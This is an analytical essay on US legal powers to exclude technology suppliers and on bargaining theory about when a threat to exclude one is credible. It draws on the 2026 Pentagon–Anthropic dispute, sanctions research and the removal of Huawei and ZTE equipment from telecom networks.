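# Can governments credibly sanction AI suppliers they already depend on?

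## Powers to exclude a supplier, and what it means to depend on one

The law gives governments several ways to exclude a technology supplier. An exclusion designation is an official finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all government work. Officials can use one to protect their systems from a supplier they distrust, or threaten one to get better terms. The threat is weaker if their own agencies cannot work without the supplier. That problem arises with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, because few companies make them and agencies have begun to build them into daily work.

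On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a national security risk. Both men's posts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), gave the military up to six months to phase the products out, so it could keep using software from a company its own leaders had called a risk.

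### What each power forbids

Seven federal powers can end or limit a supplier's business. One of them, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), comes in two forms. A waiver is official permission to keep using an excluded product for a stated purpose or period.

| Power | Who decides | Notice due to the supplier | Waivers | Reach into contractors' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
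| Not buying or not renewing | The buying agency | Only what the contract provides | None needed | Only through terms in other contracts |
| Suspension and debarment | An agency's debarring official | Notice and a chance to reply, which for a suspension can come afterwards | Agency head, for compelling reasons | New subcontracts above a set value, off-the-shelf goods excepted |
| Section 3252 | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | None required in advance | No waiver clause | Subcontracts on national security systems |
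| FASCSA, agency-head finding | Head of the agency | 30 days to reply, unless urgent | No waiver clause | Subcontracts on the agency's covered purchases |
| FASCSA order | Homeland Security, Defense or the Director of National Intelligence | 30 days to reply | Yes | Any supply or use in performing a covered contract |
| Ban by statute | Congress | None | As the statute allows | As the statute provides |
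| Binding directive | Homeland Security | None required by statute | As the directive allows | Systems that contractors run for an agency |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | None required in advance | Export licences | Indirect, through access to the product |

A government can decline to buy from a supplier without making any finding against it. The Northern District of California ruled against most of what the government had done to Anthropic, but it treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor as undisputed. On appeal, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with the model could simply not buy it, without a declaration that damages the maker's reputation, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) recounts. But declining to buy ends only one contract, and the supplier's products can still reach the government through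 other companies' contracts.

Agencies can suspend or debar a firm for conduct such as fraud or a serious failure to perform. The exclusion applies across the executive branch, and a debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Both measures mainly affect future awards. Existing contracts can continue unless an agency ends them, so suspension and debarment are poor tools for removing installed software.

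Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*) is narrower and faster. Congress created it in response to concerns, dating from 2010, that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. It allows the Secretary of Defense or the secretary of a military service to exclude a source from purchases for national security systems. These cover intelligence work, command and control, weapons and classified networks, but not routine payroll or logistics software. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The section does not require the secretary to hear from the supplier first. If the secretary also limits disclosure of the reasons, no court can review that action, and neither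 can the Government Accountability Office in a bid protest.

Until December 2024, a secretary also needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on an intelligence risk assessment, that the risk was "significant". Congress then removed that requirement, but the Pentagon's regulations still call for the assessment. The Energy Department has a similar power for nuclear weapons systems, which under the U.S. Code also includes a ban of up to two years on awards to a risky source.

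FASCSA covers a wider range of purchases than Section 3252. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* lets the head of an executive agency exclude a source from purchases of information technology in general, including cloud services and embedded software. Both laws make "supply chain risk" the legal ground for exclusion, but Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while FASCSA defines it as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate one. The FASCSA wording more easily covers a domestic company with no foreign ties, and much of the litigation over Claude depended on such differences.

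The supplier receives the recommendation against it and has 30 days to respond. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and hear the supplier afterwards. The agency must review each finding every year, and the power expires at the end of 2033. A supplier can challenge an exclusion only by petitioning the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, as that court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains.

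An interagency council recommends FASCSA orders. The U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities* lets three officials issue them, each for their own part of government: the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and their most sensitive networks. Exclusion orders keep a product out of new purchases, and removal orders take it off systems already running. All three officials must act to shut a supplier out of the whole government.

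Since December 2023, under an interim rule in the Federal Register (2023), contracts have included a clause that applies these orders to contractors. A contractor may not supply a prohibited product, or use one in performing the contract, unless the issuing official grants a waiver. It must also put the same terms in its subcontracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023) also requires contractors to check for new orders every three months and to report a prohibited product within three business days of finding it.

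Officials have rarely used the power. The first published order, issued in September 2025 against the software company Acronis AG, applied only to intelligence contracts and systems and had no end date, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The National Law Review noted that the order gave no reason. In Anthropic's case, the Pentagon did not go through the council. It sent the company two letters, one under Section 3252 and one under the agency-head power in FASCSA, and no FASCSA order against Anthropic existed as of April 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

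Congress can also exclude a supplier by naming it in a statute, as it did with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecom equipment, in Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. The Department of Homeland Security can act more quickly by issuing a binding directive that orders civilian agencies to remove a product from their networks, as it did in 2017 with antivirus software from the Russian firm Kaspersky. Such a directive does not apply to military or intelligence systems.

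Export controls are separate from procurement powers, but they can harm a company more than losing a government contract would. The Commerce Department uses them to restrict who outside the country, or which foreign nationals, may receive a product. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, reported in June that Anthropic would disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the government imposed controls on them. Lawfare reported that the models came back on July 1.

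### Refusing to buy, barring use and barring dealings

When the government refuses to buy from a supplier, only its own purchases change. If it also bars contractors from using the supplier's product on government work, an aircraft maker, for example, must remove the supplier's model from its Pentagon projects but may keep using it in its accounts department. If the government barred contractors from dealing with the supplier at all, the aircraft maker would have to end all its dealings with the supplier or give up its Pentagon work.

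Most of the procurement powers apply only to government work. Section 889 also bars agencies from contracting with a firm that relies on the listed equipment, even in systems unrelated to the contract. The National Law Review contrasts this with FASCSA, under which "use" means use in performing the contract. Even Section 889 does not forbid a contractor to sell to Huawei.

In a post on February 27, Hegseth wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Northern District of California found nothing in Section 3252 that authorises such a rule, or one that covers other agencies. The government's lawyers did not defend the post in full either. According to Wiley, the Justice Department told the court that the Section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude on work for other customers, or even from using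 it under a general licence to write code for a national security system, though the Pentagon could forbid the second use by other means.

An internal Pentagon memorandum of March 5 contained a third answer to the question of what contractors had to stop doing. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from all of the department's systems within 180 days and applied the prohibition to all defence industry contracts. The law firm Taft wrote in *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) that it was unclear how contracting officers would read the rules in practice. A cautious firm would probably have assumed the widest reading, so a threat can have effects that the law behind it would not support.

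### How a model gets into government systems

The simplest route is a direct licence. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, arranged for Claude to be available to all three branches. According to Taft, the health department, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several national laboratories tried Claude or built it into their work under that arrangement. An agency can close this route quickly, as the Office of Personnel Management did when it blocked access to Claude on the day of the president's order.

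Much of the military's use of Claude came through other companies. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had run Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Contractors also built the model into their own products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), drawing on the BBC, reports that one of these was the Maven Smart System, a data platform that Palantir operates and that the military used to sort and analyse intelligence. In such cases the agency's contract is with the contractor and may not name the model.

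Coding tools are harder to trace because a contractor's programmer can use a model to write part of a system and then deliver ordinary code that doesn't call the model. Whether such a system "uses" Claude is more a legal question than a technical one, and the Justice Department apparently concluded that, under Section 3252, it does not.

An agency may not know everywhere it uses a model. On March 2, three days after the order, the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Air Force Research Laboratory had to ask its contractors to search their systems and remove every Anthropic product by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), which cites a memo obtained by Breaking Defense. Contractors may not know either. The "reasonable inquiry" they must make under the Federal Acquisition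 Regulation covers only information they already have and need not include an audit. If a subcontractor never mentioned that its document search runs on Claude, a contractor can make an honest inquiry and not find out.

The supplier cannot tell how far the government depends on its model. Anthropic does not see the prompts that military users send and has no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model. Outside researchers have had to rely on public information. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected over 13,000 documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations, but they warn that public documents leave out private deals. Such a map can show that a contractor has a partnership with a model maker, but it will rarely show which government system would stop working if the partnership ended.

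### Four tests of dependence

An agency depends operationally on a supplier if losing that supplier would interrupt work the agency has to do. Heavy use alone does not establish this dependence, because an agency can quickly replace some products it uses heavily.

An agency can't switch to a rival model, however good, until it has permission to run it. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its cloud authorisations for sensitive unclassified work came separately. Tiron (2026), in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported in March that until recently Claude had been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. Both statements can be true, because a vendor may be willing to sell before its model is ready to run.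 OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, and a company that already holds clearances can move faster than one without them.

Replacing a supplier also takes time. Agencies and contractors have to find where the model is used, rewrite the prompts and software built around it, and test its replacement. On military systems, the cloud providers and the Pentagon also run their own security tests and evaluations before approving any new model. The phase-out period, the time allowed between an exclusion order and the end of use, is an official guess at how long this work will take. The memorandum of March 5 allowed 180 days. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in mid-September officials still expected to need until October to move the last classified work. The estimate was therefore fair but slightly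 short.

An agency's losses in the meantime depend on how the ban begins. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI, so the loss there was immediate. The Pentagon could make a more gradual change on its own systems because, according to undisputed evidence before the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. An agency with such a copy can keep working while it prepares the replacement, and at first it mainly loses access to newer versions. The replacement may also do the job less well. These losses, together with the money and staff time, make up the switching cost, which is everything a user loses or spends in changing suppliers.

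The last test is whether the supplier also needs the buyer. Cen and colleagues treat dependence as a source of power, and it can run both ways. An agency that depends heavily on a supplier can still have the stronger bargaining position if the supplier would suffer more from a break. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another vendor, which suggests that the company thought it could do without the contract. It had much more to lose among its private customers, many of which might also want defence work. A ban on all dealings with Anthropic would have put that business at risk, whereas a ban on government purchases alone would not.

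## Theory of when a threat to exclude a supplier is credible

A government that threatens to exclude a supplier starts a two-step game. It makes a demand backed by the threat, and the supplier yields or refuses. If the supplier refuses, the government enforces the exclusion or backs down. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) describes most theories of economic sanctions between countries as versions of this game, so data on sanctions are also relevant to threats against suppliers.

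The game is easiest to solve backward, starting with the state's decision whether to exclude a supplier that has refused its demand. Exclusion may give the state more control, because it removes a product the state distrusts or makes way for a rival that accepts the disputed term. It also sets a precedent for other suppliers and protects the state's reputation for carrying out its threats. The state must weigh these gains against the switching cost, which here consists of one-off costs, losses during the transition and any later gap in quality. The threat is credible if the state would find it worth carrying out after a refusal, which means V > C, where V is the value of enforcing the threat and C is the switching cost.

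The supplier can make the same calculation. If it expects the state to back down, it will refuse, however much exclusion would hurt it. If it expects enforcement, it compares its loss from exclusion, L, with its loss from conceding, K. Conceding may lead staff to resign, customers to leave, and the state to demand more because it has seen the supplier give way. The threat is effective only if L > K.

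A threat to exclude a supplier has to be both credible and effective to work. If it is credible but not effective, the supplier still refuses, and the state loses the product without getting the concession. If it is effective but not credible, the supplier refuses because it doesn't expect the state to follow through. If it is both, the supplier concedes and the state never has to carry out the threat.

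Wanting a concession badly does not make a state's threat to exclude a supplier credible. The Pentagon, for example, wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", a contract term that bars a supplier from forbidding any lawful use. Excluding a supplier that refuses such a term does not help the state obtain it unless a rival will accept it or the exclusion scares other suppliers into accepting it.

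### A worked example

Suppose an agency's present AI model is worth 100 a month to it, in arbitrary units, and the best substitute is worth 90. Both cost the same, and the agency looks 36 months ahead. Switching takes six months, during which the agency loses a further 40 a month, and the one-off costs are 200. Suppose instead that the substitute already has its security clearances and has been through trials. It is worth 98 a month, takes one month to bring in and costs 50 to install.

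| | Unprepared substitute | Cleared substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gap over 36 months | 36 × 10 = 360 | 36 × 2 = 72 |
| Further loss during the transition | 6 × 40 = 240 | 1 × 40 = 40 |
| One-off costs | 200 | 50 |
| Enforcing must be worth more than | 800 | 162 |

With the unprepared substitute, the state must value enforcement at more than 800, which is over a fifth of what the present model would have been worth to it in three years. With the cleared substitute, 162 is enough. More than half of the difference comes from preparation. If the agency cleared and tested the substitute without improving it, so that it was still worth only 90, the threshold would fall from 800 to 450.

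The quality gap matters more the further ahead the agency looks. An agency that expected rivals to catch up within a year would count only 12 months of the gap, and its threshold with the unprepared substitute would be 560. Misjudging the substitute's quality by 5 units a month would make the agency's estimate wrong by 180, almost as much as all the one-off costs.

### What a phase-out period changes

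The figures above assume that the agency loses its model on the day of the order. With a phase-out period, each of the first six months saves the agency 50 (40 in transition losses and 10 in quality), so a six-month phase-out lowers the threshold from 800 to 500. After that the substitute is ready, so each extra month saves only 10.

If the state believes the product is dangerous, a phase-out prolongs the danger. In these units, a state that freely grants six months must rate the danger at less than 50 a month, or it would have done better to cut the supplier off sooner. The state can still defend the delay by arguing that a sudden gap in its operations would be a greater risk.

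A phase-out makes the threat of exclusion more credible, but also less effective because the supplier loses less. Suppose the supplier earns 20 a month from the government and conceding would cost it 650. Immediate exclusion would cost it 720 over 36 months, so it should concede. With six months' grace, it would lose only 600 over the same period, so it should refuse. The grace period also gives it time to sue, find other customers or wait for the government to change its mind.

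The state's position improves over time if it prepares a substitute. Once the agency has paid the one-off costs and the substitute is ready, the only remaining cost of excluding the supplier is the quality gap, worth 300 over the remaining 30 months. A threat that the supplier correctly judged to be a bluff in the first month may therefore be credible by the sixth.

### How each side's losses shape the terms

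Most disputes end in an agreement, and its terms depend on each side's outside option, meaning what that side would get without one. Under the standard formula, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side gets its outside option plus half of the amount by which the agreement's total value exceeds the two outside options combined.

Without a deal, the agency in the example loses C and the supplier loses L. If the supplier gives the agency an improvement in terms worth t, the agency ends up C + t better off than without a deal and the supplier L − t better off. Nash's solution is the t that makes the product of those two gains as large as possible:

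t = (L − C) / 2

When the supplier stands to lose 720 and the agency 800, t is −40, so the agency should expect to make a small concession. With the cleared substitute, the agency stands to lose 162 and t rises to 279 in its favour. Preparing a substitute therefore improves the agency's terms by 319, even if it never switches. A wider ban also improves its terms. If the ban also cost the supplier 10 a month in sales to contractors, the supplier's loss, L, would rise to 1,080, and even an agency without a substitute could expect a t of 140 in its favour.

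These results hold only if talks might collapse. In models based on the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 work, the parties take turns making offers, and neither can gain by threatening to leave if leaving would make it worse off than accepting the deal on the table. An agency that would lose 800 by leaving, and places no value on enforcement, therefore gains nothing from its threat. The two approaches differ over whether the parties can end up with a break that neither wants. Governments and companies sometimes do, so the supplier cannot completely ignore a threat that the agency would be unwise to carry out.

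The formula also requires something the parties can divide. Price is easy to split, but whether the military may use a model for a certain purpose is harder, although a list of permitted uses can sometimes make a compromise possible. Drezner, following the political scientist James Fearon's work on war, lists indivisible issues among the reasons rational parties fail to settle. The parties may also hide how much they are willing to bear, or be unable to promise convincingly that they will keep a deal. All three problems can arise in a contract dispute.

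### Hold-up after the investment

The agency in the example probably had several bidders when it first chose a model. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson 2009) explains how that competition disappears. As buyer and supplier work together, they invest in equipment and skills that lose value outside the relationship. Staff gain some of these skills simply by doing the job. The two parties come to need each other, so renewing the contract becomes a negotiation between them rather than a contest among many bidders. Williamson (1985) had earlier named this change the "fundamental transformation".

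Economists call it hold-up when one party exploits the other's investment to demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press whose owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. That rent just covers $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can therefore find an excuse to cut the rent by almost $2,000 a day, and the owner still earns more by accepting than by switching to the other customer.

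If no other press is quickly available, the owner can also hold up the publisher by inventing breakdowns or high maintenance costs and asking for more rent. Klein and colleagues point out that a threat to remove the press is credible even if removing it would be illegal, because a newspaper loses heavily from a delay of days and a court may take longer to act. For the same reason, a government's threat of exclusion can work on a supplier that expects to win in court eventually.

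In the worked example, the supplier could worsen its terms by up to 800 over three years, or about 22 a month, before the agency would leave on cost grounds alone. With the cleared substitute, the limit falls to 4.5 a month. The switching cost that makes the state's threat hard to believe is also the most the supplier can extract. But the supplier also has investments at stake, such as Anthropic's facility clearance and Claude Gov, which are worth little without government customers.

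Buyers who foresee hold-up can pay for standby facilities that would otherwise not be worthwhile, as Klein and colleagues note, or invest less in any one supplier. Williamson adds that they can make what they buy less specialized, with some loss of performance. An agency might write its software to work with two models and give up features that only one of them has. Courts also limit what each side can threaten. A supplier that can get a quick injunction loses less from an unlawful exclusion, so the law affects how well a threat works, even though legality and effectiveness are separate questions.

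### Who depends more on whom

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined one party's dependence on another as increasing with how much it cares about the goals the other helps it reach, and decreasing with how easily it can reach them elsewhere. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A. Power is therefore a feature of a relationship, and it makes little sense to call a government or a company powerful without naming the party it has power over. Two parties can also depend heavily on each other, in which case neither dominates but each can do the other great harm.

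Emerson derived four ways for the weaker party to restore the balance. For a state that depends on an AI company, they come to the following:

- It can care less about what the model provides, for example by keeping some tasks with human staff.
- It can develop other suppliers.
- It can make its business more valuable to the company, through larger or longer contracts.
- It can cut the company off from its other customers.

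A ban on all commercial dealings with a supplier, like the one Hegseth announced, belongs to the last of these. It raises L without lowering C, so it does not help the agency work without the model. Developing other suppliers lowers C but does not raise L. A state that relies only on the wider ban may frighten the supplier more without making its own threat easier to carry out.

Before Emerson, the economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Every state can interrupt commerce across its borders, and Hirschman argued that this gives it power over any partner the interruption would hurt. Eichengreen, writing in March 2026, uses "influence effect" for Hirschman's idea that a dominant state can arrange its trade so that a break would hurt the partner more than itself.

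Recent measurements support the view that size alone does not give a buyer this kind of power. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), a model by the economists Ernest Liu and David Yang shows that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Liu and Yang (2025) also found that countries expecting disputes adjust their trade in advance to gain more power. A government does much the same when it spends a year clearing a second AI model before making demands of its current supplier. A very large buyer with no substitute ready may have less power over a supplier than a small buyer that can switch within a month.

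Hirschman's argument concerns pairs of countries, whereas *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman 2019) concerns networks. Many global networks, such as those for payments and data, run through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (Farrell and Newman's "panopticon effect") or deny others access (their "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state also needs "appropriate domestic institutions and norms", so it may control a hub but lack the legal power to use it.

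The Pentagon is the hub of a network of contractors, and a clause in its contracts can close much of that network to a model maker. The maker can also be a hub if many contractors build on the same model. But the panopticon effect is weak for Anthropic, because it does not see the prompts that military users send. Farrell and Newman's condition about institutions also matters more against a domestic supplier than a foreign one, because a domestic company can go to the same courts and legislature that gave the state its powers.

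### Making the threat harder to withdraw

Williamson credits the concept of a credible threat to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a bargainer can become stronger by giving up the option of backing down. If the other side can see that the bargainer can't back down, or that doing so would do it serious harm, the other side must either concede or have the threat carried out against it.

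A state can make its threat more credible by paying part of the switching cost early. If the agency in the example had spent the 200 and finished its preparations before making its demand, only the quality gap of 360 would have remained. The state can also pass a statute that leaves officials no discretion to relent, or have its leaders make the threat in public, so that backing down would embarrass them. Public threats cost less than preparation, but they can also raise K, because a company that yields in front of its staff and customers loses more than one that quietly amends a contract. If the company has already publicly vowed not to yield, both sides may be unable to back down.

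Expected future disputes have a similar double effect. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) presents a model in which both sides consider later conflicts as well as immediate costs. A state that expects to face many defiant suppliers has more reason to enforce its threats, since other suppliers learn from each case. But a supplier that expects more demands has more reason to refuse the first. When both expect a long series of disputes, threats become more credible but less effective, and the state is more likely to have to carry them out.

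### Why sanctions on record look like failures

If a threat succeeds, the government doesn't carry it out. Research that covers only imposed sanctions therefore includes most of the failures but leaves out many of the successes. This selection problem affected much of the early research. The best-known dataset, by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, put the success rate of sanctions at 34%, but only five of its 116 cases ended at the threat stage.

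To find the missing cases, Drezner studied 195 disputes over foreign trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, areas in which American procedures make threats public. In 69% of them, the United States never imposed the sanctions. It won significant concessions in 66.7% of those cases, compared with 41.7% of the cases in which it did impose them. The gap was widest for labour standards, where threats alone succeeded in 15 of 26 cases and imposed sanctions succeeded in none of seven.

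This comparison overstates how often threats succeed, because a threat that fails and leads to sanctions is not counted in the threat-only group. If every imposed sanction began as a threat, the success rate for threats alone should be calculated over all 195 episodes. That rate would be 46%, only slightly above the rate for imposed sanctions. The selection problem still remains, because a study of imposed sanctions would have missed the 90 of 115 successes that came without any sanctions.

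Threats also account for much of what sanctions achieve in a larger dataset, though less than Drezner's figures suggest. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, 40% of which never went beyond a threat. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, it reports 576 successes, 45% of them at the threat stage and the rest after the sender imposed sanctions. *Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) uses a subset of the same data and a stricter definition of success, and finds that only 21.4% of 625 threats worked. Governments carried out 58% of the threats that failed, and 32.6% of those sanctions succeeded.

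The same problem affects the record of excluded suppliers. Exclusion orders and lawsuits are usually public, but a company that quietly accepts a new contract term may leave no trace. In well-known removals such as those of Huawei and Kaspersky, either a threat failed or the state wanted the product gone whatever the supplier offered. These cases are therefore better evidence of whether a state can carry out an exclusion than of whether threats win concessions. Governments may also keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail, which, as Drezner acknowledges, biases the record the other way.

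If both sides knew how much the other stood to lose and could adjust the demand accordingly, nobody would ever impose sanctions. One explanation for why states do is that they don't know whether a target is weak and would soon give in, or tough and would hold out. A weak target therefore has a reason to pretend to be tough, and the state must sometimes carry out its threat. Suppose a weak supplier gains 60 if the state backs down and loses 140 in a short exclusion before it yields. On average, bluffing leaves the supplier worse off than yielding at once if the chance of enforcement exceeds 60 / (60 + 140), or 30%. If it would lose 540 in the short exclusion instead, the threshold falls to 10%. In this model, states should therefore carry out their most painful threats least often.

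Morgan and Kobayashi tested that prediction and found that governments were instead more likely to impose sanctions when they expected the target to suffer more. Threats that would be costly for the sender to carry out succeeded less often, as the credibility condition implies, but this result was no longer statistically significant when they added control variables. Overall, they found essentially no support for the model's predictions about how the two sides respond to each other. The measures were rough because coders sorted expected costs into levels using newspaper reports and histories, which is a reason for caution about both the failed test and any claim that the data confirm the bargaining model.

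They explain this by arguing that sanctions impose a one-off cost of adjustment, whereas most models assume a loss that continues until someone gives in. Once firms have found new partners, neither government has much left to offer the other. The same is true in the worked example once the agency has switched, after six months. Going back would bring it 10 a month for 30 months, or 300. If returning cost as much as leaving did, 440, the agency would accept the supplier's original concession and return only if it valued that concession at more than 140. The state therefore has most of its bargaining power before the switch is complete.

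### Divided governments, punishment and uncertain substitutes

The model treats the state as a single decision-maker, but the official who issues a threat rarely bears all the losses from enforcing it. A minister may gain from looking firm while programme offices lose months of work. If the minister bears only a quarter of the losses, the threshold in the first example falls from 800 to 200, and the threat is credible even though the government as a whole would lose by carrying it out. Divisions within government can also weaken a threat, because agencies can ask for waivers or move slowly. Morgan and Kobayashi stress that a sanction does little harm if nobody enforces it. They were writing about private firms that trade across borders, but the point also applies to contractors who must find and remove an AI model from their own systems.

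A supplier will also consider whether the exclusion will last. Suppose it sees a 30% chance that a court or a later administration will cancel the order before the order does any damage. Its expected loss falls from 720 to 504, so a concession that costs 650 is no longer worth making. The supplier can then reasonably refuse to concede, even if it fully expects the current government to carry out the threat.

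Some leaders value punishment for its own sake, or for its effect on voters. Drezner reviews theories in which governments impose sanctions they expect to fail, either because they think the target deserves it or because the public demands action. The model could include these benefits in V, which would make the threat credible at almost any switching cost. But a supplier gives in only if it expects that doing so will prevent its exclusion. If it suspects that the leader will exclude it anyway, conceding means bearing K as well as L. Suppliers may therefore believe a threat from a leader known to be vindictive and still refuse to concede.

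Drezner's evidence counts against punishment as a general explanation, since the United States stopped at a threat in more than two-thirds of those episodes. But most of the episodes were routine disputes that officials handled under fixed procedures, and a public quarrel between a president and a company may go differently. The reasoning also risks being circular, because anyone can explain an exclusion afterwards by saying that the leader must have valued it highly. Williamson recalls that early work on transaction costs got a bad name because some hidden cost could likewise explain any outcome. The model is useful only if the estimate of V comes from evidence that predates the decision, such as what officials said they wanted or how they treated other suppliers.

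The state may also not know how good the substitute is. Suppose it values enforcement at 600, and the unprepared substitute is equally likely to be worth 98 or 82 a month. The average is 90, so the expected switching cost is still 800 and the state should back down. If a trial shows that the substitute is worth 98, the switching cost is 512 and the state should enforce. If the trial shows that it is worth 82, the cost is 1,088 and the state should still back down. A supplier that knows about the trial but not its result faces an even chance of exclusion, so its expected loss is 360. It would make a small concession to avoid that loss, but not the one that costs it 650.

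Only the agency knows how its trials of other vendors went, and only the supplier knows how good its next model will be. Both have reasons to exaggerate, so the supplier should give little weight to a minister's statement that other vendors are ready. Trial results that the supplier can check are much harder to dismiss. If the agency says nothing about its trials, the supplier may reasonably suspect that they went badly.

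## Case histories: removing Huawei and ZTE from telecom networks

The worked example above assumed a switching cost, but real figures exist for telecom equipment. Removing Huawei and ZTE from phone networks took years and, in the United States, billions of dollars of public money. The two Chinese companies had often undercut rivals such as Ericsson and Nokia, and many carriers had built networks on their equipment before Western officials decided that Beijing might use it to spy on those networks or disrupt them. The United States, Britain and Germany each set out to remove at least some of the equipment, and each had to decide how long carriers could keep using it.

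### An export ban that affected rural carriers

On May 16, 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, so nobody could supply them with most American goods, software or technology without an export licence. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, cited a 13-count indictment that accused Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran, and did not mention spying on phone networks. The bureau said it would presume against granting any licence.

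The Entity List does not ban using Huawei equipment, but it restricted sending software or technical information to Huawei, which a carrier may have to do to get a fault fixed. The US Commerce Department therefore issued a temporary licence, effective May 20, 2019, that let carriers keep their existing networks running. It was supposed to last 90 days.

The Commerce Department extended the 90-day temporary general license for Huawei five times, to almost 15 months. The first extension moved the end date from August 19 to November 18, 2019 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019), and the second moved it to February 16, 2020 (Tzinova, 2019, *Commerce Department Extends the Temporary General License for Huawei*). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended the second extension, made in November, by saying that customers in remote areas would "otherwise be left in the dark" (U.S. Department of Commerce,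 2019). The third added 45 days to avoid interrupting rural networks, according to Converge Digest. The fourth ran to May 15, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020) set the last end date at August 13, 2020.

In March 2020 the department asked the public whether to keep extending the licence. All 13 companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep it, some for another three to 18 months and some permanently. The other 12 replies, from individuals and anonymous writers, strongly criticised Huawei or the licence and called for the licence to be removed immediately. In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed with the companies that repeated short extensions burdened everyone, but it let the licence lapse. It made only one part permanent, an exemption for cybersecurity research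 and the disclosure of vulnerabilities, because equipment that nobody can patch is a security risk.

According to the Rural Wireless Association, as many as a quarter of rural carriers were still using Huawei equipment at that point. Ending the licence did not get the equipment out, and much of it was still in place two years later, when the government approved the first applications to replace it. The carriers may have exaggerated how badly they needed the licence, or they may have got by on spare parts, individual licences and the surviving exemption.

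### Section 889 and its waivers

Section 889, which Congress passed in August 2018, restricted the government's own purchases in two stages. From August 13, 2019, agencies could not buy the listed equipment, which includes some Chinese video surveillance products as well as Huawei's and ZTE's. From August 13, 2020, they could not contract with a firm that used it. The second stage was much harder to comply with, because a contractor had to check the equipment in every office, including those abroad. The government expected this to cost contractors more than $10 billion in the first year.

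Congress exempted from the ban services that connect to another company's network, such as roaming, and equipment that cannot route user data or make it visible. An agency head could also grant a one-time waiver if the contractor gave a compelling reason, listed the equipment and supplied a plan to phase it out. These waivers had to end within two years of each stage taking effect. The Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers without that limit, and gave the Pentagon one until September 30, 2020, for purchases the Pentagon considered low-risk. The U.S. Agency for International Development received a longer one because its partners in some countries had little choice of network.

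Both stages of Section 889 began on the dates in the statute, whereas the Commerce Department kept postponing the end date of its temporary licence. This was probably because the department could postpone its own deadline with a short notice, but only Congress could postpone Section 889. Waivers eased some of the pressure on particular buyers without delaying the ban for everyone. Huawei challenged the law as an unconstitutional punishment, and a federal court in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020.

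### Paying carriers to replace their networks

Neither measure removed equipment from the networks of carriers that did no government work. In November 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, had barred carriers from spending a federal subsidy on Huawei or ZTE products, but that left installed equipment in place. Congress then created a programme, generally known as "rip and replace", to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment.

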